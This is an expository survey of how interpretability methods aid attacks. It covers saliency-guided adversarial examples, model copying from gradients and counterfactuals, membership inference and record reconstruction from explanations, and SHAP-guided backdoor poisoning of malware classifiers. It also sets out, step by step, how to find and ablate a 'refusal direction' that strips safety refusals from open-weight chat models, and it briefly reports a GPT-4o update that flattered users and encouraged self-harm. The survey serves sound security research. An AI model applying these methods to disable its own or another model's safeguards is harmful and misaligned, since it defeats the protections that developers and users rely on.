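# Interpretability tools used to attack the models they explain

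## What interpretability tools reveal and why attackers can use it

Interpretability is the study of how a model's inputs and internal computations produce its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes the rules a neural network follows. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights. Anyone can observe how the resulting system behaves, but they can't simply read the reasons from its weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces its modern form from inspections of image classifiers around 2014 to methods that, by mid-2024, could extract recognisable concepts from language models with billions of weights. Most of this work has been meant to help with debugging, auditing and, increasingly, safety.

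The same tools help people who want a model to fail. Someone who learns what makes a chat model refuse a dangerous request also learns what to disable to get the request answered.

### A classifier with two features

The simplest case needs only arithmetic. Suppose a bank scores loan applications on two features, yearly salary x₁ and outstanding debt x₂, both in units of €10,000, by the rule

s = 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 5

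and lends when s is zero or more. An applicant with a salary of €30,000 and debts of €20,000 scores 9 − 8 − 5 = −4, and the bank says no.

A gradient is a list of numbers giving how much an output changes when each input, or each value inside the model, changes slightly. Here it is the pair of weights, (3, −4). An attribution is a score for how much each feature contributed to the output. One simple version multiplies each weight by the feature's value, which gives +9 for salary and −8 for debt. These scores and the constant −5 completely explain the decision.

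It also shows exactly how to reverse the decision. Debt has the larger weight, so €10,000 less debt is enough to raise the score to zero, whereas salary alone would have to rise by about €13,300. If both can change, the shortest change runs along the gradient and has length |s|/‖w‖ = 4/5, or €8,000, made up of €4,800 more salary and €6,400 less debt. An honest applicant can use these numbers as advice and pay off a loan, but a dishonest one can use them to leave €10,000 of debt off the form. If the bank checks debts against a credit register but doesn't verify salaries, inventing a salary is easier, despite its smaller weight.

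Deep networks are not linear, but they behave almost linearly near any given input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used this to explain an image classifier. Close to an image I₀, the score for a class is roughly wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. A single backward pass through the network computes w, and drawing the size of each pixel's gradient over the image makes a saliency map. Boxes derived from these maps located objects with a 46.4% error rate in a public challenge, although the network was trained without any boxes. The paper also says the map shows which pixels need to change least to move the score most, and gives this as a reason to expect the map to fall on the object. An attacker can use the same map to choose which pixels to change.

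The overlap goes further than a shared gradient. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest alternative input that would have received a different decision ("with €10,000 less debt you would have had the loan"). An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. As Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out, one optimisation problem yields both: find the x′ that minimises

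d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y_des)

where the first term keeps x′ close to the original x, the second pulls the model's output f(x′) towards the desired answer, and λ sets the balance. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derived conditions under which popular methods for the two tasks are equivalent, and bounds on how far apart their solutions can lie otherwise.

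Some researchers have concluded that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. Freiesleben makes a good argument that they differ. A classifier that is always right still has counterfactuals, since an image of a 3 can be changed slightly into an image of a 9, but it has no adversarial examples, because it classifies every input correctly. So an attacker who can only alter inputs depends on the model's mistakes, such as approving a loan because the applicant declared two extra pets. (A perfect model would still process a forged form as if it were true, but that weakness is in the bank's checks.) An attacker who can change what happens inside the model does not depend on such mistakes.

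### Activations, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector, often thousands of numbers long, that the network computes at one layer and one token position. In a transformer, the design behind most current chat models, every layer reads from and adds to a running activation vector called the residual stream. Apart from some rescaling, the stream after any layer is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers have added so far. If someone adds a vector from outside, later layers therefore process it as if an earlier layer had added it.

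A single entry of an activation seldom has one clear meaning, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions instead. Suppose an activation has only two entries, h = (2, 1), and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) represents positive sentiment. Their dot product, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, measures how strongly the activation expresses positive sentiment. For an activation of (1, −2), it would be −1. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues regard as an approximation that works in some settings and has known counterexamples.

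One way to find such a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from activations. For example, researchers record activations for film reviews labelled positive or negative, fit a linear classifier, and take its weights as the direction. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it in any later layer. To test whether it does, researchers remove the information by subtracting the part of h that lies along u, which gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6) and a probe score of zero. If the model's behaviour then changes, the direction contributed to it, but unchanged behaviour doesn't rule this out because the model may have another way to reach the same result.

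A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. The usual method averages the activations over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtracts the average over examples of the unwanted one. The modified activation is h + αv, where h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then gives way when the patient blames stress. A vector built from contrasting examples of standing firm and giving in should make the chatbot keep to its advice, without retraining. Making α negative is just as easy, and would push the chatbot to give in sooner. Steering can be brittle, though, and vectors built from one set of examples often lose their effect on related tasks.

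Probes and steering vectors both start from a concept that the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a very large dictionary of directions, by minimising

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and z lists how strongly each direction is active. The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps most directions switched off. Each direction is an SAE feature, found without labels, and it often matches a recognisable concept: one feature might respond to mathematical notation, another to chairs and tables.

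A feature can detect a concept without giving control over it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do this kind of research by themselves, found that several agents picked out features that separated texts almost perfectly, but very few of those features reliably steered the model's writing. Most attackers need that control, though someone trying to evade a monitor that watches activations may only need to know what the monitor detects.

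### How a chat model comes to refuse

After pretraining, a language model predicts the next token and will continue a dangerous question much as it continues any other text. Developers then train it to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example conversations, including some where a harmful request gets a polite refusal, which makes such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training shifts the chat model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Refusing a harmful request scores higher than complying, so this training also encourages refusal.

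Neither step deletes what the model knows. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Refusal is therefore a behaviour that leaves the underlying capability intact. For each prompt, the network has to compute somewhere in its activations whether to refuse, and later layers have to convert the result into words.

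A jailbreak is any method that makes a safety-trained model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks disguise the request so that the model wrongly computes whether to refuse. Safeguards against these attacks have improved, but the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. Other jailbreaks leave the request unchanged and alter the result of the computation, which requires access to the model's internals. In many chat models, that result lies largely along one "refusal direction" in the model's activations.

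### Access to the internals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes levels of access to a model. Black-box access means that a user can send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune. Some interfaces fall between the two, such as one that also returns the probabilities of candidate tokens. An attacker with black-box access can write prompts by hand, search by trial and error, or try attacks developed on another model. Gradient-based attacks and nearly everything in the previous pages about activations require white-box access.

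The US standards agency NIST (2025) instead defines a white-box attacker by what the attacker knows, which includes the training data as well as the model. Few people who download a model know its training data. The narrower definition, which requires only access to weights and activations, is more useful here because the methods above need nothing else.

Who has white-box access depends mostly on how a developer releases the model. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a closed model as one users reach only through the developer's own interface, so the developer can see what they do with it, restrict it or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify. Everyone who downloads it has white-box access, and nobody can recall it. Casper and colleagues' 2026 paper compares two OpenAI releases. When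 outside evaluation found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Filters that check a model's inputs and outputs don't help much, since whoever runs the model can switch them off.

Some open-weight models are quite capable. Using 2025 data, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) placed the best of them about one year behind the best closed models.

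### Why explanation brings control

Barez and colleagues call the techniques of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies a model's internal computations, "inherently dual-use". They can be used for attacks because testing a causal explanation of a behaviour involves controlling that behaviour. For example, finding that a direction in a model's activations is active when the model refuses a request doesn't show that the direction causes refusals. Researchers test this by intervening on the direction and showing that refusals appear or disappear. A causal explanation therefore identifies something an attacker can change to induce or suppress a behaviour, and stronger evidence for the explanation makes it more useful for that purpose.

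Researchers who build interpretability tools sometimes acknowledge that attackers could use them. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) develops steering for language models that generate text by gradually removing noise. It warns that an adversary with white-box access could push outputs towards biased or deceptive content while keeping them fluent, in ways that ordinary prompting could not.

Attackers also need less understanding of a model than defenders do. An attacker who finds a direction that switches refusal off can use it even if other structures also contribute to how the model represents refusal. A developer who wants to certify that a model contains no mechanism for deception needs a more complete explanation, because the mechanism might be in a part that nobody examined. The field mostly produces partial explanations, which suit attackers better than defenders.

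Locating the component behind a behaviour does not guarantee that changing it will have the intended effect, and a change that works on one model may fail on another. Attackers who have a model's weights can also use cruder methods, such as retraining it on harmful examples, so a successful attack based on interpretability does not by itself show that interpretability made the attackers more capable.

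### Using an explanation and falsifying one

A separate literature covers attacks on the explanations themselves. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) targets two popular tools that explain a decision by altering the input many times and recording how the output changes. The altered inputs usually don't look like real data, so a dishonest developer can wrap a biased model in a layer that recognises them and answers them with a harmless model. On real cases the wrapped classifier is as biased as before, but the explainer reports nothing wrong. Slack and colleagues hid extreme racial bias this way on real datasets, including COMPAS, a set of records on American criminal defendants. *SHLIME* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company wants to use a biased classifier for decisions on bail, parole or credit, and regulators who can only query it rely on an explainer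 to check that it is fair. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) surveys many more such manipulations, which mislead audits, debugging and scientific work.

In those attacks, the explanation is false, the attacker usually controls the model, and the victim is the person reading the explanation. In the cases covered in the following sections, an outsider attacks the model using an explanation that is accurate, or accurate enough to act on. A more faithful explainer would help to solve the regulator's problem, but it would not stop the outsider and would probably help them.

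## Explanations used to fool, copy and backdoor classifiers

Years before chat models appeared, outsiders were using accurate explanations to attack classifiers of images, customer records and software files. All the cases here are research experiments rather than crimes, so the people who ran them often tried to measure how much the explanation helped.

### Choosing which pixels to change

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack based on the idea behind gradient saliency maps, which Simonyan and colleagues had published two years earlier. The attack aims to make a network that reads handwritten digits from 28 × 28 pixel images give a particular wrong answer, such as a 7 for an image of a 0. The attacker needs the network's weights to compute gradients, but not the training data.

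A toy network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each rounded to 0 or 1, shows how gradients can help an attacker. Its output was 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). Both points round to (1, 0), for which the right answer is 0, so a change of 0.06 to one input produced a confident mistake. Where either input is close to 0, the gradient is small and a change of that size has almost no effect. An attacker who can see the gradient can therefore find the points where a small change alters the output most.

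The original kind of map covers only one class, which isn't enough for a targeted attack, because brightening a pixel might raise the score for 7 but raise the score for 1 even more. The attacker's version therefore keeps a pixel only if brightening it would raise the target class's score and lower the combined score of all the others. It ranks the remaining pixels by the product of the two effects.

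Few single pixels both raise the target's score and lower the others, so the attack searches for pairs. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, brightening one pixel raises the target's score at a rate of 5 but also raises the others by 0.1, while brightening a second lowers the target by 0.5 and the others by 6. Neither pixel does both alone, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9, which gives the pair a rank of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55. The attack turns the best pair fully white, recomputes the map and repeats until the network gives the wanted answer or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

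They made 270,000 attempts, one for each of nine wrong answers on 30,000 images, and 97.10% succeeded. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or 32 out of 784, and took less than a second each. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time. The network was hard to push towards answering 1 or 7, and easy to push towards 0, 8 or 9.

The paper also concludes that people can't perceive the changes, which is more than its experiment supports. Online participants read 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly, and about 90% of digits with up to 14.29% of the pixels changed. But they were asked which digit they saw, not whether the image looked tampered with. Since every changed pixel goes to full brightness, the altered images have visible specks. The sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was also always higher for altered images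 than for genuine ones, although Papernot and colleagues saw no reason to expect this simple check to work elsewhere.

Other researchers had already used gradients to fool image classifiers with changes too small for people to see. The saliency map reduced the number of features that had to change, which matters most when an attacker can't adjust everything a little. Papernot and colleagues expected the map to help with malware, where most edits would break the program. Gradient searches for jailbreak text, covered later, face a similar limit because an attacker can't change a token slightly.

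How close the explanation and the attack are is easiest to see on a blank image. Simonyan and colleagues had a second technique, which draws a typical image of a class. It starts from a blank and adjusts the pixels to maximise

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the score of the class for image I and the second term keeps the pixel values small. Papernot and colleagues ran their attack on a blank image too. For 0, 2, 3 and 5, the pixels that it switched on formed a digit people can recognise.

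### Copying a model from its gradients

A company that keeps its model's weights secret may still reveal the model's gradients when it explains its decisions. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) examines how many explanations an outsider would need to rebuild a secret model.

One query is enough to copy a linear model if it returns both the gradient and the score. The bank's rule from the previous section, s = 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 5, has the gradient (3, −4) for every applicant, so a single gradient reveals both weights. The score of −4 for the applicant with a salary of 3 and debts of 2 then gives the constant, since −4 − (9 − 8) = −5. Someone who sees only scores has three unknowns and needs three applications. The difference is small with two features, but for a linear classifier of 784-pixel images, one gradient replaces 784 predictions.

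Returning a probability instead of a raw score doesn't help. If the bank reports f = σ(s), where σ maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, the gradient becomes f(1 − f) × (3, −4). The rejected applicant would see a probability of about 0.018 and a gradient of about (0.053, −0.071). Dividing the gradient by 0.018 × 0.982 gives back (3, −4), apart from rounding error.

The paper's main theorem extends this to networks with one hidden layer, of the form

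f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

where each of h hidden units has a vector of input weights Aᵢ and an output weight wᵢ. A unit contributes only where Aᵢ·x is positive, so it has a boundary at which it switches on. Between boundaries the network is linear and its gradient constant, equal to the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the units that are on. Crossing one boundary changes the gradient by exactly that unit's wᵢAᵢ, apart from the sign.

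For example, the network f(x) = 2 max(x₁, 0) − 3 max(x₂, 0) has gradient (2, 0) at (1, −1) and (2, −3) at (1, 1). The second unit switches on between these points, and the difference between the gradients, (0, −3), gives its weights. Milli and colleagues find the boundaries where units switch on or off by repeatedly halving a segment of a random line, then use a few ordinary predictions to determine the signs. If the weight vectors of the h hidden units are linearly independent, the method recovers an equivalent network with high probability from on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of inputs. Using predictions alone takes on the order of d × h queries for d inputs, so the method reduces the number of queries by roughly a factor of d.

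No such theorem covers deeper networks, so they trained a copy to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs. A small convolutional network for digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when it received only predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the same type of network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 prediction queries. Smoothing the gradients, as commercial explanation tools might, made practically no difference. The outsider didn't need realistic images. With random noise as queries, 10 gradients produced a digit classifier with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 predictions produced one with 71%.

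The advantage was smaller for larger targets. For two larger image networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients saved only a factor of ten, and they helped very little when the copy was a ResNet-18 and the target a VGG11. The explanation service was also hypothetical. I don't think these results show a threat to every model with an explanation feature, but small models make many decisions about credit or insurance, and returning raw gradients from one comes close to publishing its weights.

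Counterfactual explanations reveal a model's decision boundary because each one is a point just across it, and an attacker with enough of these points can trace the boundary. *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks through explanations (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), describes a copy that agreed with its target on about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries, on census data. The attackers knew only the separate distribution of each feature. More recent attacks can exactly rebuild a decision tree or a random forest (a collection of such trees) if the service returns the nearest counterfactual. They often need orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier attack did.

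Gradients also became useful against bigger networks and without any real data. An attack called MEGEX, which generates its own query images, reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, while the same kind of attack without gradients took 20 million. Most services would still notice 2.5 million queries.

Many of these comparisons change more than the explanation. A new attack may also have a better optimiser or cleverer queries, and then nobody can tell what the explanation contributed. Oksuz and colleagues propose measuring

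Δ = M(prediction and explanation) − M(prediction only)

where M is the attack's score and the attacker's knowledge and number of queries stay the same. One study of image classifiers came close to this. Adding explanations improved the copy by up to 1.25 and 1.53 percentage points on two easy datasets, and by up to 9.25 and 7.45 points on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version. Those are useful gains, but nothing like the jump from 784 queries to one.

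Copying a model saves a competitor the cost of development. It also gives the copy's owner white-box access to a model that behaves like the original, which makes the saliency attack above possible again. The usual distinction between black-box and white-box access is therefore incomplete, because a service can keep its weights secret and still return explanations that let an attacker do most of what they would have wanted the weights for.

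### Finding out who was in the training data

Explanations can also expose the people whose records trained a model. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has someone's record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, confirming that a person's record was in the set reveals their diagnosis.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations give this away. The attacker submits a record, receives the prediction with an explanation, and guesses. Half of the records were always training members, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. The guess uses a single number, the variance of the explanation across features:

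Var(φ) = Σ (φᵢ − μ)²

where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i and μ is the average attribution. If the variance is below a threshold, the attacker guesses "member".

This works because training lowers the model's error on its own examples, which tends to push the decision boundary away from them. Small changes to a training record then hardly affect the output, so its attributions are small. Attributions of (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), for example, have a variance of 0.06. A record outside the training set is more likely to lie near a boundary, where the attributions might be (1, −2, 1) and the variance 6. To choose the threshold, the attacker can train similar models on similar data and find the value that separates their members from non-members. With three such models, the chosen threshold did nearly as well as the best possible one.

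They ran 100 attacks on each of six datasets, with results that depended heavily on the type of explanation.

| Explanation | Result of the attack |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | Beat guessing on shopping records and Texas hospital stays, but was ineffective on images and on two datasets with few features |
| Integrated gradients (the average gradient on a path from a blank input) | Closest to the plain gradient |
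| Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (two other ways of passing a score back to the inputs) | Broadly similar to the gradient |
| SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the input) | No better than guessing |
| LIME (a simple model fitted to the outputs for altered inputs) | No better than guessing, in smaller experiments |
| Most influential training records | Revealed some members with certainty |

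The attacks succeeded on the shopping and Texas records, where the target models were much more accurate on their training data than on new data (100% against 75% for shopping, 98% against 52% for Texas). Such a gap means that a model has partly memorised its training set. On census records and the records of diabetic patients, the gap was zero or three points, and no attack beat guessing. Image models also had large gaps, but the variance of the gradient fluctuates so much from one picture to the next that it was a poor indicator of membership.

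The correlation between gradient size and membership also depended on the number of features. In artificial data, there was almost no correlation with up to about 100 features. It appeared between about 1,000 and 10,000 features, then weakened as the models began to fail at the task.

Even where the attack worked, Shokri and colleagues found that an attacker trained on several sources of information at once did no better than one trained on the strongest source alone. An attacker who could compute the model's error on a record gained nothing detectable from the model's explanation. Explanations matter most when a service returns only a label and the reasons for it, because the attacker then has little other information.

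They conjectured that LIME and SmoothGrad are safe, because both query the model on unnatural inputs where its behaviour has little to do with the training data. I don't think the evidence that LIME is safe was strong. LIME is slow to compute, so the experiments on it were small, and in the same small setting the ordinary gradient attack also failed on the shopping records.

Later work has undermined the conjecture by showing that neither images nor LIME is safe in general. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that alters the pixels an explanation ranks as most or least relevant and measures how the model's confidence falls. On 100-class photographs, and with any of seven explanation methods including LIME, it reached an AUC of about 0.92 to 0.93. (AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing.) At a threshold that wrongly labelled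 one non-member in a thousand as a member, it identified 2.2% to 3.7% of the members. But a version that altered regions of the image without any explanation also improved substantially on older attacks, so only part of the gain comes from the explanations.

Attacks that use counterfactuals have had mixed results. In one experiment on brainwave data, counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. Another study used only the distance from a record to its counterfactual. Its best setting identified about 5% of training-set members at a 1% false-positive rate, and several other settings were close to random guessing.

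Explanations leak membership most directly when they show the training records that most influenced a decision. A training record often strongly influences its own prediction, so an attacker who submits one may get it back, which proves it was in the training data. When the explanation listed five records, this exposed 21% of the census records, 24% of a set of dog and fish photographs and 63% of the hospital records. Unusual people were often more exposed. Children under ten made up only 0.2% of the hospital data, and all of them were exposed. But Black people in the census data were slightly less exposed than average.

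Shokri and colleagues then tried to extract training sets without starting from any known records. They steered each query away from the influence of records they had already found, and recovered the representations of 1,790 of the 1,800 photographs but only 4% to 5% of the census and hospital records. The models were simple and had about 2,000 training records each, so these recovery rates don't carry over directly to large systems.

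### Recovering the record behind an explanation

An explanation can reveal private information about a person who was never in the training data. Suppose a bank sends each applicant a letter with Shapley values, which divide a model's score among the features. For a linear model, feature i contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ is the applicant's value and mᵢ is the average value. If salary is measured in units of €10,000 and has a weight of 3, an applicant who earns €30,000 when the average is €40,000 gets a contribution of 3 × (3 − 4) = −3. The letter doesn't state the salary, but anyone who reads it and knows the weight and the average can compute the salary as 4 − 3/3 = 3, or €30,000.

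The attack still partly works on real models, which are rarely linear, and with commercial tools, which approximate Shapley values. According to Oksuz and colleagues, researchers submitted their own records to Google, Microsoft and IBM services to learn how inputs relate to Shapley values, then reconstructed features of other people's records from their explanations. The features that mattered most to the model were the easiest to recover. In a related experiment, race or sex could be inferred better from explanations than from predictions, even when developers had removed those attributes from the model's inputs, because other features act as proxies.

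This changes who needs protecting, because the letter itself has become a sensitive document. Preventing a model from memorising its training data does not protect an applicant who posts their letter online or has it stolen.

### Hiding a trigger in the training data

The attacks described so far target a finished model, but attributions can also help someone who tampers with the training data. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studies programs that use a file's features to decide whether it is malicious.

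Security companies train malware classifiers on millions of files, many from platforms where anyone can submit them. Antivirus engines label the files, so an attacker can't submit malware marked as safe. In the paper's threat model, the attacker instead submits harmless files that contain a hidden trigger, which is a particular combination of feature values. The engines correctly label these files harmless. A classifier trained on them learns to associate the trigger with harmless software, and later classifies malware containing the trigger as harmless. The attacker has to know which features the classifier uses, but doesn't control the labels or the training.

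Attackers can use attributions to choose a backdoor trigger. Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a tool that estimates Shapley values, to see which features most influence the classifier and in which direction. They compared triggers in regions of the feature space where the model has little evidence for either class with triggers that imitate patterns already common in harmless software. SHAP can work from a model's outputs alone, so neither approach depends on the type of model.

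The main tests used 600,000 labelled Windows files, half of them harmless. Poisoning 1% of the training set, or 6,000 files, was enough to defeat a classifier built from decision trees. The trigger involved 8 of 2,351 features, and the classifier still performed normally on files without it. Its overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so a company that checked only the usual statistics would not have noticed the attack.

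The "detected" column below gives the share of triggered malware that the poisoned classifier still caught, counting only files that a clean classifier had recognised.

| Attacker and target | Poisoned share | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Can change any feature; decision trees, Windows files | 1% | under 3% |
| Can change any feature; neural network, Windows files | 1% | 5.05% |
| Can change only 17 features and query the model; decision trees, Windows files | 1% | 44.62% |
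| Must keep files working; random forest, PDF files | 1.5% | 21.09% |
| Must keep apps working, no access to the model; linear classifier, Android apps | 2% | 42.9% |

The first two rows make the attack look more effective than it would be in practice, because most features of a real program can't take arbitrary values. A general tool for Windows files could edit only 17 of them, and even then 34% to 39% of the malware it managed to alter stopped working as malware. However, a criminal needs only one working program and can write it with the trigger in mind.

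Keeping the classifier secret didn't stop the attack. Severi and colleagues computed attributions on a different model and used the resulting trigger against the decision trees. An attacker who could choose any features still lowered detection of triggered malware by about 82 percentage points. An attacker with a fifth of the training data did almost as well as one with all of it. The weakest attacker they tested had limited data, no access to the model and only 17 features to work with. This attacker lowered detection by about 11 points at a poisoning rate of 1% and by about 40 points at 4%.

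They tried three defences, which all search the training data for suspicious files. An isolation forest, a method that looks for outliers, did best. Against the triggers chosen for their leverage, it found all 6,000 poisoned files and restored detection to 99% or more, but it also discarded 11,000 to 15,000 legitimate files. Clustering and a method based on spectral signatures discarded between 45,000 and 138,000 legitimate files and still missed many poisoned ones.

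No method found the triggers that imitate ordinary software, although the isolation forest caught about 200 of the 6,000. But these triggers were much weaker in that realistic Windows setting, where the poisoned classifiers still detected 83% to 85% of the malware that carried them. So on Windows files the attacker had to choose between a strong trigger that a defender could remove and a stealthy one that often failed. The stealthy triggers worked far better on PDF files and Android apps, as the last two rows of the table show.

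The successful defence examines only the most important features, because it assumes the defender knows the attacker will target them. When applied to all the features, the same method found only about 1% of the poisoned Windows files. The defender therefore has to use much the same attributions as the attacker.

### The right to an explanation

People who are denied a loan or a job by an algorithm have a strong claim to know why, especially when the model is a commercial secret. Governance frameworks often call for both transparency and privacy. Shokri and colleagues ask whether a "right to explanation" inevitably conflicts with the privacy of the people in the training data. They are fairly optimistic that methods exist which respect both, though probably with worse explanations. They argue that someone can imitate a model's behaviour as long as people can use it, whereas leaking the training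 data is a side effect that better methods might avoid.

I think the conflict is narrower than the phrase suggests. An applicant needs reasons for one decision about one real person, while most of the attacks above need numerical explanations for many invented people, often to several decimal places. A bank could give applicants their reasons without offering the explanations most attacks need. But the two become harder to separate as explanations become more useful. An applicant benefits from several realistic alternatives ("pay off this loan, or wait until your salary rises"), and Oksuz and colleagues report that realistic and varied counterfactuals also make a model easier to copy.

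A model can still be attacked when the service running it refuses to explain its predictions. An outsider can build explanations from the predictions themselves, and some attacks keep part of their advantage that way. Others use someone else's report, or a simplified model that the company published to explain the real one. Blocking one of these routes usually leaves the others open.

The strongest formal remedy is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any single record can change the model's behaviour. An explanation computed only from such a model can't weaken this guarantee. *DeepLeak* (2026), a study of how to harden explanations against membership inference, also cites work that applies differential privacy to the explanations themselves. Oksuz and colleagues collected test results for this and the other main proposals.

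| Remedy | Effect | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy in training | Limits what anyone can learn about a training record | Can substantially damage accuracy and explanations; doesn't stop copying or protect the record being explained |
| Clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations | Reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% | Up to 3.3% average loss of usefulness; tested on membership inference |
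| Differentially private counterfactuals | Brought copying down towards its level without counterfactuals | Advice keeps only some of its value |
| Small adversarial changes to explanations | Changed the accuracy of copies by at most 0.65 points | Almost no protection |
| Noise in the predictions only | Left an explanation-guided attack with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89 | The explanations remain exposed |
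| Limits on the number of queries | Slows copying down | Attackers can spread queries over many accounts, and the best attacks need few |
| Access controls and deletion of old reports | Makes it harder to steal other people's explanations | No help if the recipient shares the report |

The most encouraging result, in the second row, comes from *DeepLeak*, which tested 15 explanation methods. An explanation's sensitivity and sparsity predicted its leakage better than the name of the method did, which may explain why blanket rules about particular tools don't work well. It is not known whether similar protection would hold against copying. Almost everything about explanations of language models also remains an open question, and mature privacy attacks on them are still scarce.

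The average loss of 3.3% may also fall unevenly. The records that explanations expose most are often unusual ones, so a system that protects them has to blur or withhold more of its explanations for people with such records. Shokri and colleagues worry that members of a minority may have to accept either a higher risk of exposure or a worse explanation, even though protecting minorities from biased decisions is one of the main reasons for demanding explanations.

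## Removing refusal by deleting one direction

Attacks on classifiers work through the inputs or the training data, but someone who downloads an open-weight chat model can edit the model itself. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how chat models represent refusal internally and found that erasing one direction from a model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, while adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones.

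The experiments covered 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had taught refusal through supervised fine-tuning on examples and others through training on preferences, so one company's training method could not explain a result that all the models shared.

### Finding the direction

The method starts from averages. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded its activations at the point where it had read the whole request but had not yet written a word. The candidate direction is the difference between the two means,

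r = μ − ν

where μ is the mean activation on harmful instructions and ν the mean on harmless ones. Averaging cancels most of what distinguishes one request from another, such as topic and length, and leaves what separates the two groups. In two dimensions, if the harmful mean is (3, 5) and the harmless mean is (0, 1), the difference is (3, 4). It has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

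This produces many candidate directions per model, because activations differ between layers and token positions. The researchers chose one using a separate set of 64 instructions. Removing the direction had to suppress refusal and leave the model's behaviour on harmless requests almost unchanged, and adding it had to induce refusal. They also excluded candidates close to the model's output, which might have worked only by blocking the opening words of a refusal. A later check on Llama 3 8B supports their choice. The edited model repeated a refusal sentence word for word when a user asked it to, so the edit had not simply removed the phrase.

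The two sets of instructions differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model refuses them, so a difference of means can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues call the vector the "refusal direction" because of what it does, and accept that it might represent something closer to "harm" or "danger".

### Erasing and adding it

Directional ablation subtracts from an activation x its component along r:

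x′ = x − r(r·x)

Here r has length one. In the earlier example, removing the component of x = (2, 1) along r = (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6). Everything perpendicular to r stays the same. In a real model, this removes one dimension out of thousands. The researchers ablated the direction throughout the network because otherwise a later layer could write it back into the residual stream.

They measured the effect on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They scored each answer on whether it contained a stock refusal phrase and whether a second model judged it safe. In Llama 3 8B, ablation cut the share of answers with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share judged safe from 97% to 15%.

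The two scores can disagree, partly because a model that no longer refuses may still give a wrong or useless answer. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 70B neither refused nor complied, but explained that no such proof exists. An edited Gemma 7B answered a request for bomb-making instructions with what amounted to a recipe for a bath bomb. On another request, Qwen 72B began with a refusal and then gave an answer that the judge found harmful.

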